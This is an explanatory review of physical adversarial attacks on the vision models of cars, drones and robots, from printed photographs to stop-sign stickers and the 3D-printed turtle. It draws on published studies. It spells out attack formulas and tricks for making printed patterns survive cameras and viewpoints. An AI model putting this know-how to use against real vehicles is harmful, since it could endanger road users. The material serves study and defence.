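# Fooling robots, cars and drones through altered objects, without access to their vision models

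## What an attack through a modified object is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often only slightly, so that a machine learning model gets it wrong while people still see it correctly. In most research, a program changes some pixel values in an image file and passes the result straight to a classifier. A physical adversarial attack puts the change on a real object instead. The attacker hangs up a poster, puts stickers on a road sign or wraps a car in patterned film, and the alteration reaches the model only through a camera.

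Such attacks matter most for physical agents, which are machines that act in the world based on sensor data, such as cars, drones and robot arms. A perception model, usually a neural network, turns camera images into labels, positions or features for the rest of the system. An attacker may try to stop the system from detecting a real stop sign (a hiding attack) or make it detect a pedestrian who is not there (an appearing attack). The usual tool is a patch, a printed pattern covering a limited area of an object or scene. Researchers score these attacks by their attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack has its intended effect. That rate means little unless the reader knows whether a trial was a single video frame, a drive or a whole task.

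### Noise, occlusion and deliberate patterns

The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Take an image x and a classifier f that labels it correctly. They looked for the smallest change r that makes the classifier give some chosen wrong label l:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r still a valid pixel value.

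The search uses the model's gradient, a list of numbers giving how fast the model's error changes as each pixel gets brighter or darker. Thousands of tiny changes, each chosen to increase the error, add up to a larger error. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) calls these changes "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations".

Random noise has no such direction and lowers accuracy far less. On handwritten digits, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, Szegedy and colleagues brought one network's accuracy to zero with changes whose standard deviation was about 0.06. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to people, but accuracy was still 51 per cent.

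Occlusion is harder to rule out. A large enough sticker hides part of the object, and a model may fail for that reason alone, whatever the sticker shows. A success rate reported without a control therefore mixes the effect of occlusion with that of the pattern. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) compared every optimised roof decal with an ordinary decal of the same size. Each trial used a single simulated aerial image of a vehicle that the model had located correctly without a decal. Against DeepLabv3, a model that assigns a class to every pixel, one optimised decal succeeded in 76.8 per cent of trials and the ordinary decal in 17.3 per cent, so most of the effect came from the pattern. Against the object detector YOLOv8n, the same two decals succeeded in 4.1 and 3.7 per cent of trials, so nearly all of that small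 effect came from having something on the roof.

### Subtle changes and visible but unremarkable ones

Work on image files usually limits how much each pixel may change, so that people don't notice the alteration. This limit is hard to keep on a real object. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) contrasts its faint, whole-image changes with printed eyeglass frames that another group had made to defeat face recognition. The frames covered few pixels but changed them a great deal. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a review by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), calls such changes "inconspicuously visible", meaning that people see them but don't find them unusual.

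Much of the evidence on cars, drones and robot arms concerns visible patterns. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) points out that a physical pattern has to keep working as lighting, pose and distance vary, which pushes attackers towards bold designs. Its own patterns imitate natural wear and damage. Visible patterns still meet the definition of an adversarial example, because a driver who notices scuffs or stickers on a stop sign still reads it as a stop sign.

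Attacks work less well when the altered object has to look ordinary. Shrestha and colleagues made one decal in which they could set every pixel freely and another limited to coarse shapes, flat areas of colour, printable inks and a plausible cargo-style design. Against a model whose weights they had, the first decal succeeded on 4.2 per cent of images and the second on 0.1 per cent.

### From the object to the motor

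The attacker considered here alters objects and does not interfere with the camera, the lens or the data stream. This excludes much related work. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) describes attacks that exploit a camera's rolling shutter, which reads the image row by row, or its image-processing settings. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also covers sensor spoofing and jamming, which it lists separately from adversarial patterns.

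An object also cannot change from one frame to the next to suit the view. Shrestha and colleagues measured how much this lowers the success rate of attacks on 24 simulated images. Every attack succeeded when they fitted a separate printable decal to each image, but a single printable decal for all vehicles, heights and positions succeeded on 41.7 per cent of the images.

Between the object and the machine's movement lies a chain of steps, and a pattern can lose strength at any of them.

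Printing alters the pattern first, because printers cannot reproduce every colour on a screen. When Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, the average chroma (roughly, vividness) dropped by about 46 per cent. Lighting then adds glare, shadow and colour casts. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) found that 99 per cent of pixels differed between a digital patch and the printed version as a camera recorded it. But 78 per cent of pixels also differed between two photographs of an unchanged scene taken 30 seconds apart, so the size of the differences is more informative than their number. The largest change in any pixel averaged 221 brightness levels for the printed patches and 75 for the repeated photographs.

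The lens then blurs and distorts the pattern, and from far away the pattern covers few pixels, so its fine texture averages out to a flat tone. In the aerial study, each image pixel covered 5.6 centimetres, about the width of seven cells of the pattern, so the individual cells could not reach the model.

The sensor adds its own noise. *ISPCloak* (2026) separates this into shot noise, which depends on the amount of light, and read noise, which does not. The camera's image signal processor then turns the raw readings into a finished picture. It corrects the black level and white balance, fills in the missing colours at each pixel, converts the colour space and adjusts the tone curve. Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) showed in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* that these steps can destroy an attack pattern, amplify it or even introduce one. Attack designers had long assumed that the steps leave a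 pattern intact.

The perception model then processes the finished picture, and a weakened pattern may still shift the model's scores without changing what the system reports. In tests by Biton and colleagues, average detector confidence was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with a digitally inserted patch and 0.90 with the printed one. At those averages, a system that accepts detections above 0.5 would report the object in all three cases.

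Tracking, or some other form of memory, then joins detections from successive frames into objects with a position and speed. A planner uses those objects to compute a path and speed, and a controller turns the plan into commands for motors, steering or brakes.

### Why a wrong label need not become a wrong action

Trackers exist partly because detectors make mistakes. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) studied a common tracker design in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*. At 30 frames per second and with recommended settings, the tracker accepts a new object after 6 frames of steady detection and drops a known one only after 60 frames without a match. To erase a stop sign that the tracker already follows, an attacker therefore has to fool the detector for 60 frames in a row. If frames fail independently, even an attack with a 98 per cent success rate per frame has only about a 30 per cent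 chance of doing this (0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.30).

An attacker can also exploit this memory. Jia and colleagues also tried shifting the detected box slightly to one side instead of erasing it, so that the tracker computed a false velocity and predicted that the object was moving in the wrong direction. Altering three frames succeeded nearly 100 per cent of the time on 20 driving clips, compared with at most 25 per cent for erasing the box. However, they edited the video digitally and had access to the detector's gradients.

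In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether attacks on stop sign detection would make a car fail to stop. They printed signs from three published attacks, filmed them on a real road from 45 metres down to 4, and fed the measured detection rates into a simulated car with tracking, planning and control. The best attack had a per-frame success rate of 71.2 per cent, but none of the attacks made the simulated car run the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour.

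This was mostly because of distance. At 30 miles per hour the car needed about 15 metres to stop. One of the attacks hid the sign well from far away, but between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found it in 90.4 per cent of frames, so the tracker had the sign before the car had to brake. The simulation dropped detections at random within each distance band. Real failures may come in longer runs, which are harder for a tracker to bridge, so a road test could give worse results. The zero violation rate also applies only to those attack designs. When Wang and colleagues designed the pattern around the car's braking and the sizes at which the sign appears, the violation rate rose by around 70 per cent.

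Small perception errors can also do more harm than they seem to. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) reports a search for errors that look benign on common perception metrics but make a simulated vehicle's planner fail. Researchers therefore value closed-loop tests, in which the machine's actions change what its camera records next. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) gives the stop-sign result as a central reason for running such tests on hardware. The results of closed-loop tests can be hard to interpret. In *ReasonBreak* (2026), which attacked driving models that reason in words before they steer, corrupted inputs usually made driving less stable, but when a model was already failing, they sometimes removed one kind of incident and introduced another.

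### What the attacker knows about the target

The target model is the one the attacker wants to fool. Most cases fall into one of four levels, based on how much the attacker can learn about it.

An attacker who has the target model's weights can compute gradients through the model and optimise a pattern against it directly. This is a white-box attack, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines as one where the attacker has full knowledge of the system. NIST says the main reason to study such attacks is to test systems against a worst-case adversary.

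With query access, the attacker can send the model inputs and see its outputs but cannot look inside it, as with a paid image-recognition service.

An attacker can also buy the same car or drone, hold patterns in front of it and watch what it does. Each trial is slow, and the attacker may still be unable to read the vision model's weights, but the tests use the same camera, image processing and tracker as the target.

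The last attacker doesn't have the target model's weights or a copy of it, and can't query it, so the attacker first tries the pattern on the target during the attack itself. An attack made without the target's weights or query access is called a no-access attack, and it depends on a pattern made with some other model also fooling the target.

Papers often call such attacks black-box, which causes confusion because definitions of the term differ. Wiyatno and colleagues use it when the attacker can observe only the target's outputs, while Kurakin and colleagues use it for an attack built without any access to the model. NIST's definition covers both, from minimal knowledge to none. The term can therefore describe both an attacker who can make thousands of queries and one who has a single untested sticker.

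### Surrogate models and the discovery of transfer

An attacker who lacks the target's gradients can use those of a surrogate model, a model that the attacker has access to and that does the same job as the target, such as a public traffic-sign detector. The attacker optimises the pattern on the surrogate and then shows it to the target. If the two models have similar boundaries between classes, a change that crosses a boundary in one will often cross the corresponding boundary in the other. A pattern is said to transfer if it still has its effect on a model or camera it was not made for.

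Szegedy and colleagues, in the paper that named adversarial examples, found that examples made for one network can also fool another. They split a set of digit images in two and trained networks on each half, so networks from different halves shared no training images. Examples made for a network from the first half caused 5.9 per cent errors on a network of the same design from the second half, a weak effect, though random noise of equal strength caused only 2.4 per cent. When they strengthened the changes to a standard deviation of 0.1, the error rate rose to 43 per cent, against 2.7 per cent for noise.

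Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, measured transfer between five types of model, again on digits. At least 49 per cent of the examples made for one neural network also fooled another trained on separate data. Transfer between different types of model varied widely. Depending on which model the examples were made for, a neural network misclassified 0.8 to 38 per cent of them, and a decision tree 47 to 89 per cent.

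Papernot, Jha and colleagues turned transfer into an attack method in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). They started with a handful of images, had the target label them, and trained a surrogate on the answers. Then they generated new images along the directions in which the surrogate's output varied most, had the target label those too, and repeated the cycle. A classifier hosted by MetaMind misclassified 84.24 per cent of the adversarial examples made on the surrogate. The attack needed query access, and the researchers had set up the classifier on their own account. They already thought someone could conceivably alter traffic signs with stickers or paint to the same effect.

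### A different model and a different camera

All of these early transfer experiments gave the attacker's image file, unaltered, to a different model, with no camera involved. In their main experiment, Kurakin and colleagues instead kept the same model but printed the images and photographed them with a phone. A machine on the road usually runs a different model from the one the attacker used and also receives the pattern through a camera. If the pattern fails, the failure alone does not show which of these changes caused it.

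The camera alone can affect whether an attack works. Phan and colleagues kept one classifier fixed and varied only the image signal processor in front of it. They crafted changes that fooled the classifier with one chosen processor, at a 92 per cent success rate on raw images, but left its answers intact with other processors. They did the same for particular lenses, at 90 per cent. They had to optimise the changes for this selectivity, so the results don't show that an ordinary patch depends as heavily on the camera.

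According to *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026), better simulation of light and optics has largely solved the problem of getting a pattern to work in the physical world, and transfer between models is now the most critical obstacle. A test by Shrestha and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that the physical problem is largely solved. Their printed decals had no successes when photographed on die-cast model vehicles. However, the test was too small to rule out a true success rate of up to 13.3 per cent, which includes the 12.1 per cent predicted in simulation.

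## Printed photographs shown to a phone app, 2016

Kurakin and colleagues used ordinary office equipment to test whether subtle changes to an image would still fool a network after the image was printed and photographed. They targeted Inception v3, a Google network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large public image collection. They did not tailor the altered images to printing or photography, so they regarded their success rates as a lower limit on what a more specialised attack could achieve.

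### Three ways to alter an image

Each of Kurakin and colleagues' methods works within a limit called ε (epsilon). A pixel in a colour image has red, green and blue values, each between 0 and 255, and ε is the most that any of them may change. They printed no images with ε above 16, about 6 per cent of the range. At that level, people see little or no noise.

The fast method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had introduced in 2014, takes a single step:

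X′ = X + ε · sign(∇J(X, y))

Here X is the original image, X′ the altered one and y the correct label. J(X, y) is the model's error, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to y. ∇J is the gradient of that error. The sign function keeps only the sign of each number in the gradient, so nearly every pixel value moves up or down by the full ε.

The basic iterative method takes many small steps and computes a new gradient after each one:

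X₀ = X, Xₙ₊₁ = Clip(Xₙ + α · sign(∇J(Xₙ, y)))

The step size α was 1, and at ε = 16 the method took 20 steps. If a step leaves a pixel value more than ε from its original, Clip resets it to the nearest permitted value. A value can go up in one step and down in the next, so many values end up between the two limits and the pattern is finer.

Both of these methods push the model away from the correct label without choosing a wrong one. ImageNet has many similar categories, so the result may be no more than one breed of sled dog mistaken for another. The least-likely-class method picks the label u to which the model gives the lowest probability for the original image, and then reduces the error for that label:

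X₀ = X, Xₙ₊₁ = Clip(Xₙ − α · sign(∇J(Xₙ, u)))

The minus sign makes u more probable at each step. A successful attack of this kind can turn a dog into an aeroplane.

### From the office printer to the phone

Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and altered versions of each image side by side on an office printer at 600 dots per inch. They photographed the sheets roughly straight on with a hand-held Nexus 5X phone under normal indoor lighting. They deliberately did not carefully control the lighting, angle or distance, to see whether the variation would destroy changes that depended on exact pixel values.

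A program then found QR codes in the corners of each sheet, corrected the perspective and cropped every image to its original size. If it missed a code, the researchers discarded the whole photograph, typically losing 3 to 6 per cent of the images. The cropping made the test easier than a real scene would be, because the classifier always received the picture centred and at the right scale.

They tested each method at ε = 2, 4, 8 and 16, with 102 randomly chosen images per condition. They also ran every condition on 102 images selected because Inception v3 labelled the clean file correctly and the altered file wrongly, with at least 80 per cent confidence. The selected images represent an attacker who can choose to display the pictures that work best on the computer.

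### The destruction rate

To measure what printing and photographing removed, Kurakin and colleagues defined a destruction rate. It covers only images that the model labels correctly when clean and wrongly when altered, and it is the share of those that the model labels correctly again after some transformation T. Let C be 1 if the model labels an image correctly and 0 if not. Then, summing over all images,

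d = Σ C(X) · (1 − C(X′)) · C(T(X′)) / Σ C(X) · (1 − C(X′))

If 48 images meet both conditions and the model labels 6 of them correctly from the photograph, the destruction rate is 6/48, or 12.5 per cent. They found this rate for the fast method at ε = 16. All of the selected images meet both conditions, so their destruction rate equals the model's accuracy on photographs of the altered images.

The table gives results for the randomly chosen images at two strengths. The first three columns of figures show the percentage that Inception v3 labelled correctly.

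| Method | Altered files | Photographs of altered images | Photographs of clean images | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, ε = 16 | 36.3 | 36.4 | 79.8 | 12.5 |
| Basic iterative, ε = 16 | 28.4 | 49.0 | 72.9 | 40.4 |
| Least-likely class, ε = 16 | 1.0 | 60.0 | 71.1 | 72.2 |
| Fast, ε = 4 | 33.3 | 52.9 | 72.5 | 46.7 |
| Basic iterative, ε = 4 | 12.7 | 48.0 | 63.7 | 52.4 |
| Least-likely class, ε = 4 | 9.8 | 75.8 | 76.8 | 90.3 |

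The fast method at ε = 16 reduced accuracy on photographs from 79.8 per cent for clean images to 36.4 per cent for altered ones. The correct label was still among the model's five highest-ranked labels for 67.7 per cent of the photographs of altered images.

The least-likely-class method almost always fooled the model when the altered images were supplied as files, but it was the weakest method when they were printed and photographed. At ε = 4, the model classified photographs of the altered images about as accurately as photographs of the clean ones.

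The destruction rate counts any wrong answer after photographing as a survival, including one the camera caused, so it needs to be read alongside the results for clean prints. In the first row, one in eight successful examples lost its effect, yet overall accuracy on the altered images hardly changed between files and photographs. The model must therefore have mislabelled photographs of some altered images that it had labelled correctly from the file. Printing and photographing also lowered accuracy on the clean images in that condition, from 85.3 to 79.8 per cent.

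Each condition had about 100 images, so the accuracy figures have a margin of error of up to ten percentage points. This makes it hard to distinguish between neighbouring values of ε, but the gap between destruction rates of 12.5 and 72.2 per cent is far too large to be due to chance.

### Why finer changes were lost

Kurakin and colleagues suggested that the iterative methods rely on subtler changes, which printing and photographing are more likely to destroy. To see which part of the process was responsible, they applied single transformations on a computer to 1,000 images, all at ε = 16. Changing the brightness or contrast destroyed less than 5 per cent of the fast and basic iterative examples and less than 20 per cent of the least-likely-class ones. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression destroyed many more, up to 80 or 90 per cent for the iterative methods, but no transformation destroyed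 every example.

These results are consistent with how each change affects fine detail. Changing the brightness raises or lowers neighbouring pixels together, which preserves the differences between them. Blur averages neighbouring pixels, so a rise in one cancels a fall in the next, and JPEG compression discards much of the same fine detail. The fast method's pattern is coarser and uses the full ε almost everywhere, so more of it remains after averaging.

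*A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016) also found that compression helped less against stronger perturbations, using the fast method on a different network, OverFeat. At ε = 1, compression raised accuracy from 23 to 48 per cent, not far below the 58 per cent for clean images. At ε = 10, it raised accuracy only from 9 to 17 per cent.

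As a control, they also shuffled the pixel changes that compression had made at random across the image and added them to the altered image instead. Accuracy at ε = 1 then fell to 7 per cent. An equal amount of random disturbance had made accuracy worse, so compression had helped because of where and in which direction it changed the pixels.

An attacker can respond by using only coarse changes from the start. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) split image changes into components that vary slowly or quickly across the picture and kept only the slowest 18 per cent, roughly. In tests on image files, these coarse changes got past smoothing, denoising or resizing steps placed in front of a network far more often than unrestricted changes did. But people could see the coarse changes at ε = 16, while unrestricted changes of the same size stayed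 invisible, so ε alone is a poor guide to what people notice. Shrestha and colleagues similarly account for the camera's limits by blurring the decal during optimisation to match the detail that a camera at the chosen height can record.

Unexpectedly, selecting the most convincing examples helped the attacker only with the fast method, where the destruction rate at ε = 16 fell from 12.5 to 5.1 per cent. The rate rose from 40.4 to 60.0 per cent for the basic iterative method and from 72.2 to 87.5 per cent for the least-likely-class method. Kurakin and colleagues attribute the increases to how iterative methods reach very high confidence: they tune many pixel values to one another, and photographing the image destroys this tuning. The fast method takes only one step and cannot tune pixels in this way. Its high confidence probably means that the image was easy to push well past the boundary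 between two labels, which leaves some margin for losses in print.

### What the phone app added

All of these figures come from white-box attacks, in which Kurakin and colleagues tested the images on the same network they had made them for.

"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" demonstrates an attack without access to the target model. The researchers showed several printed images, clean and altered, to the TensorFlow Camera Demo, an open-source phone app that labels whatever the camera sees, and the label changed from right to wrong. In one example, the app recognised a clean print of a washing machine but mislabelled two altered prints of it. The researchers published a video and repeated the demonstration live at the security event GeekPwn, but did not report how many attempts they made or how many succeeded. The demonstration shows that a printed image can fool a model it was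 not made for, but not how often this happens.

The app's model was also fairly closely related to the attackers' own. According to the documentation for TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, the app ran a version of Google's Inception network, and anyone could download the weights. A car maker's private network, trained on different images for a different task, would be harder to fool.

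*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), the next study by Kurakin and his two colleagues, gives reason to doubt their earlier claim that, because of transfer, their results "could be extended trivially" to attackers without the model. The three researchers measured transfer between four Inception networks, using image files at ε = 16. Among examples that fooled the network they were made on, 47 to 59 per cent of those made with the fast method also fooled another network, compared with 30 to 46 per cent for the basic iterative method and 9 to 15 per cent for the least-likely-class method.

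This is the same order as in the print test. The researchers tentatively offer a similar explanation, that iterative methods fit the pattern too closely to one network's weights. An attacker who judges a pattern by its success on the surrogate may therefore choose the one least likely to work on the target.

An attacker without access to the target loses some examples to the camera and some to the change of network. If these losses were independent, about 41 to 52 per cent of successful fast examples would still work after both the camera and a change of Inception network, but only 3 to 4 per cent of least-likely-class examples would. This is a rough estimate from two separate experiments, and Kurakin and colleagues did not test the combination in any detail.

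### Later tests with printed images

How much an attack weakens when printed also depends on the target classifier. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) altered images of empty ballot bubbles so that a classifier would read them as filled in. They had the weights of all six classifiers they attacked. At ε = 16, every classifier misread all 500 altered files. They then printed the images on a black-and-white laser printer, which imitates grey with patterns of dots, and scanned them. One classifier still misread all 500, another misread 86.4 per cent, two others misread 15.6 and 3.8 per cent, and the last two misread none.

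How easily a classifier was fooled by the digital files was a poor predictor of how it did on the printed images. The altered images may have lost some of their effect in print because Mahmood and colleagues put a denoising network in front of the classifiers to clean up the scans, but did not account for it when they made the images.

Faint changes can survive printing and photographing better if the attacker includes both in the search for those changes. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), the attacker has the weights of the target, a common image classifier called ResNet-50. At each step of the search, the attacker prints the current image, photographs it and computes the model's gradient on the photograph. The attacker can't compute a gradient through the printing and photographing, so they apply the photograph's gradient to the image file as though neither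 had changed the image.

With this loop and a limit of ε = 4, accuracy on the printed images fell to zero. Changes made entirely on the computer were less effective once printed. At the same ε, Kurakin and colleagues had recorded a lowest accuracy on photographs of 32.4 per cent, for selected images altered with the fast method. The newer method therefore appears to reduce accuracy further with a change that people cannot see.

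However, the printed examples raised the model's error much less than the same kind of attack did on digital files. The method also needs more access than the 2016 experiments did, since the attacker must have both the model's weights and a camera to test with. A pattern fitted to one camera may fail on another. Later attackers have more often optimised a pattern over many simulated viewpoints and accepted that people could see it.

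Visible marks can lose much of their effect too. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that places thin coloured rectangles over roughly 1 or 2 per cent of an image. The attacker must be able to query the model but does not need its weights. A program tries out rectangles, keeps those that most reduce the model's confidence in its original label, and then tries to replace them with better ones. It may use up to 10,000 queries per image, each of which must return confidence scores.

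In a preliminary physical test, Gupta and colleagues photographed the altered images with a Pixel 7 phone from 20 centimetres away, without any tilt. The attack succeeded on 99 per cent of the image files and 46 per cent of the photographs. A rival method, IMPACT, which uses irregular patches, succeeded on 85 per cent of the files and 52 per cent of the photographs. As in 2016, the success rate fell more for the attack that had done better on the files. One reason may be that the rectangles were only one or two pixels wide in the main experiments, which is fine enough for a camera to blur.

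The phone in this test ran ResNet-50, one of the networks the attack was designed to query, so the drop from 99 to 46 per cent does not include the further loss expected on an unfamiliar model. In tests on image files, Gupta and colleagues found moderate transfer of attacks between related convolutional networks such as ResNet-50, and less between those and transformers, which have a different internal design.

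## Stickers on stop signs and the dispute over moving cameras, 2017–2018

The classifier in the 2016 print test always received pictures at the same size, but as a car approaches a stop sign, the sign grows from a few pixels to a large part of the frame and the viewing angle changes. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that this movement would defeat physical attacks. They expected a pattern made for one view to fail from most others, so a car that took a majority vote over successive frames would still recognise the sign.

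### Two distances and a test drive

Lu and colleagues attacked YOLO, a network that finds and labels objects in a scene. Their version recognised 80 kinds of everyday object, including stop signs, and they had its weights. They cropped 100 stop signs from photographs taken from a car, altered each one with three gradient methods and printed the results on A4 paper. They photographed the prints with a webcam from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which they took as equivalent to seeing a full-size sign from a few metres away. The changes were much stronger than in the 2016 test, which moved pixel values by at most 16. The fast gradient method now moved them by 51.

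From 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 65 per cent of the unaltered prints and 29 per cent of those altered with the iterative method. From 1.5 metres, it detected 28 per cent of the unaltered prints and 27 per cent of the altered ones, so the pattern had almost no effect. However, the pattern had little room to reduce detection at that distance, because YOLO already missed most of the unaltered prints.

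Lu and colleagues got a different result with a second set of patterns, made to fool a traffic-sign classifier that they had trained themselves. They altered 30 more signs this way and ran YOLO on photographs of the prints. The fast method's patterns reduced detection from 67 to 47 per cent at 0.5 metres and from 30 to 7 per cent at 1.5 metres. These patterns were coarser, so the camera could pick them up from farther away. Lu and colleagues concluded that each pattern has a distance at which it works best. The result is also weak evidence that the patterns transfer between networks, since they were made using a different one, but the drop at 1.5 metres was about seven signs out of 30.

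For the road test, the researchers fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times with YOLO running on live video. YOLO recognised the altered and unaltered prints about equally well. It labelled one altered sign a sports ball in two frames, which they put down to ordinary detector error.

These results support a narrower claim than the paper's title. None of the three methods accounted for changes in viewpoint, and Lu and colleagues left open whether someone could design a pattern that works from most viewpoints. Ian Goodfellow, who helped devise the fast method, told the news site Quartz that the altered signs clearly interfered with the detector, which the figures for 0.5 metres also suggest. Nicolas Papernot told the same site that a more sophisticated attacker would probably design a pattern to work at different angles.

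### Averaging over many views

Within days, the AI company OpenAI published an attack of this kind. Athalye (2017), in *Robust adversarial inputs*, first confirmed the weakness that Lu and colleagues had described. Inception v3 labelled an altered picture of a cat as a desktop computer, but enlarging the picture by only 0.2 per cent restored the correct label. Athalye then optimised the picture over many random sizes at once, and the result fooled the network across the whole chosen range of sizes.

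Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, called the method expectation over transformation. The attacker chooses a distribution T of things that may happen between the object and the model, such as rotation, a change of distance, dimmer light or printing errors. The attacker then looks for the altered input x′ that does best on average:

maximise Eₜ[log P(u | t(x′))] subject to Eₜ[d(t(x′), t(x))] < ε

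Here x is the original, u is the wrong label the attacker wants, and t is one transformation drawn from T. P is the probability the model gives to u, and Eₜ is the average over all transformations. The function d measures how different the altered and original objects look after the same transformation, and ε is the limit on the average difference.

Suppose an attacker is comparing two patterns, each seen from three equally likely viewpoints. The table shows the probability of the wrong label from each viewpoint, followed by the average of the natural logarithms of those probabilities.

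| Pattern | Near | Middle | Far | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.01 | −1.57 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.51 |

An attacker who considered only the near view would choose pattern A, while one using expectation over transformation would choose B, which makes the wrong label the most probable from all three viewpoints. Pattern A gives the wrong label a higher average probability, 0.63 against 0.60, but taking the logarithm heavily penalises a pattern that fails almost completely from any one view.

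The search averages gradients across views. If brightening a pixel raises the attacker's objective by 3 units in the near view but lowers it by 2 in each of the other two, the average is (3 − 2 − 2)/3 ≈ −0.33, so the attacker darkens that pixel. Details that help from only one viewpoint tend to cancel out. The attacker can't compute the average over every possible view, so Athalye and colleagues estimated it at each step from a sample of views, using 40 for solid objects. They found that a wider range of transformations generally required a more visible change.

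### The 3D-printed turtle

For a solid object, the transformation includes rendering, in which a computer draws the object from a given angle. Each pixel in the drawing is a weighted sum of pixels in the object's surface colouring, plus a constant, so the attacker can trace the gradient back to the surface colours. Athalye and colleagues used this to colour a model turtle so that Inception v3 would label it a rifle, a class they picked at random. They also simulated camera noise, lighting and the colour errors of a 3D printer.

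They printed the turtle and took 100 photographs of it from various viewpoints. The network labelled it a rifle in 82 of them, gave another wrong label in 16 and correctly labelled it a turtle in 2. They also coloured a baseball to look like an espresso to the network, which labelled it an espresso in 59 photographs and a baseball in 10. The network correctly labelled unaltered prints of both objects every time.

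The turtle showed that some adversarial patterns still work when the view changes. It is weaker evidence about a car driving towards a sign, because the camera's distance in the simulation varied only between 2.5 and 3 units, whereas a sign first seen at 60 metres looks twelve times as large from 5 metres. Athalye and colleagues also had the network's weights and did not test the objects on any other model.

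### Robust Physical Perturbations

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, applied a similar idea to full-size road signs. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations, also averages over views, but some of those views are real photographs of the sign from different distances and angles and in different light. They argued that simulation alone could miss physical effects. The method looks for the change δ that minimises

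λ‖M · δ‖ + NPS + Eᵢ[J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · δ)), u)]

The last term is the classifier f's average error over images xᵢ of the sign, measured against the attacker's target label u. Tᵢ rotates and scales the change to match the sign in each image. The first term keeps the change small, and λ sets that term's weight.

M is the mask, a grid of ones and zeros. Multiplying the change by the mask limits the change to the areas where the attacker will put stickers and keeps it off the background, which the attacker doesn't control. To choose the areas, Eykholt and colleagues first optimised over the whole sign, with a penalty for altering many pixels, and saw where the changes were concentrated. They then shaped the mask to look like graffiti, which they expected people to ignore.

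The non-printability score (NPS) comes from the earlier work on eyeglass frames. For each colour in the pattern, it multiplies the distances between that colour and every colour the printer can produce, then adds up the products. A printable colour is at zero distance from itself, so its product is zero and only unprintable colours raise the score.

The researchers built the two sign classifiers they attacked, and used the weights of both in the attacks. LISA-CNN distinguished 17 common American signs from the LISA dataset and was 91 per cent accurate on test images. GTSRB-CNN used the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, with American stop signs replacing the German ones, and was 95.7 per cent accurate.

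In the still-image tests, they photographed each sign from 15 positions, at various angles and distances of 5 to 40 feet. A photograph counted as a success if the classifier classified the sign as the chosen speed limit and had recognised an unaltered sign from the same position. On LISA-CNN, a poster covering the whole stop sign succeeded from all 15 positions, as did black and white stickers in an abstract design. Stickers that looked like graffiti lettering succeeded from 10. On GTSRB-CNN, a similar abstract design succeeded from 12.

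For the drive-by tests, the researchers filmed with a phone mounted in a car, starting about 250 feet from the sign and driving towards it at up to 20 miles per hour. They classified every tenth frame. LISA-CNN recognised an unaltered sign in all of these frames. Against the same classifier, the poster succeeded in 100 per cent of frames and the abstract stickers in 84.8 per cent. The stickers for GTSRB-CNN succeeded in 87.5 per cent.

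These rates cover a whole approach to the sign, so they are more direct evidence against the moving-camera objection than the turtle is, at least for these classifiers. But some margins were small. From one position, LISA-CNN gave the speed limit a probability of 37 per cent and the stop sign 31 per cent. The researchers had also cropped every image to the sign by hand, which became the next point of dispute.

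### Classifiers and detectors

A classifier takes an image and returns a label. A detector takes a scene, finds the regions that may contain objects, and returns a box, a label and a confidence score for each object. A car needs a detector because its camera records whole scenes rather than cropped pictures of signs.

In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (October 2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two public detectors on Eykholt and colleagues' photographs and videos. The detectors were YOLO and Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions of the image and then classifies each of them. Both detected every altered sign in the published photographs, and in the videos they detected altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues gave no detection rates for the videos and considered the result too obvious to need a significance test.

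They suggested several reasons. Cropping a sign closely and resizing it removes most of the variation in size and angle that a moving camera produces. Detectors place their boxes less accurately, so the pattern's position varies when it reaches the labelling step. The sticker team's classifiers also used images of only 32 by 32 pixels, so an attacker might need to change fewer pixels to confuse them. Finally, a detector can use the sign's surroundings as evidence.

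Eykholt and colleagues later tested part of this explanation by cropping the images partly at random. The abstract stickers still produced the chosen label in 70 per cent of cases on LISA-CNN and 60 per cent on GTSRB-CNN. Counting any wrong label, the figures were 90 and 100 per cent. Careless cropping weakened the attack but didn't stop it, so cropping alone probably doesn't explain why the detectors were unaffected.

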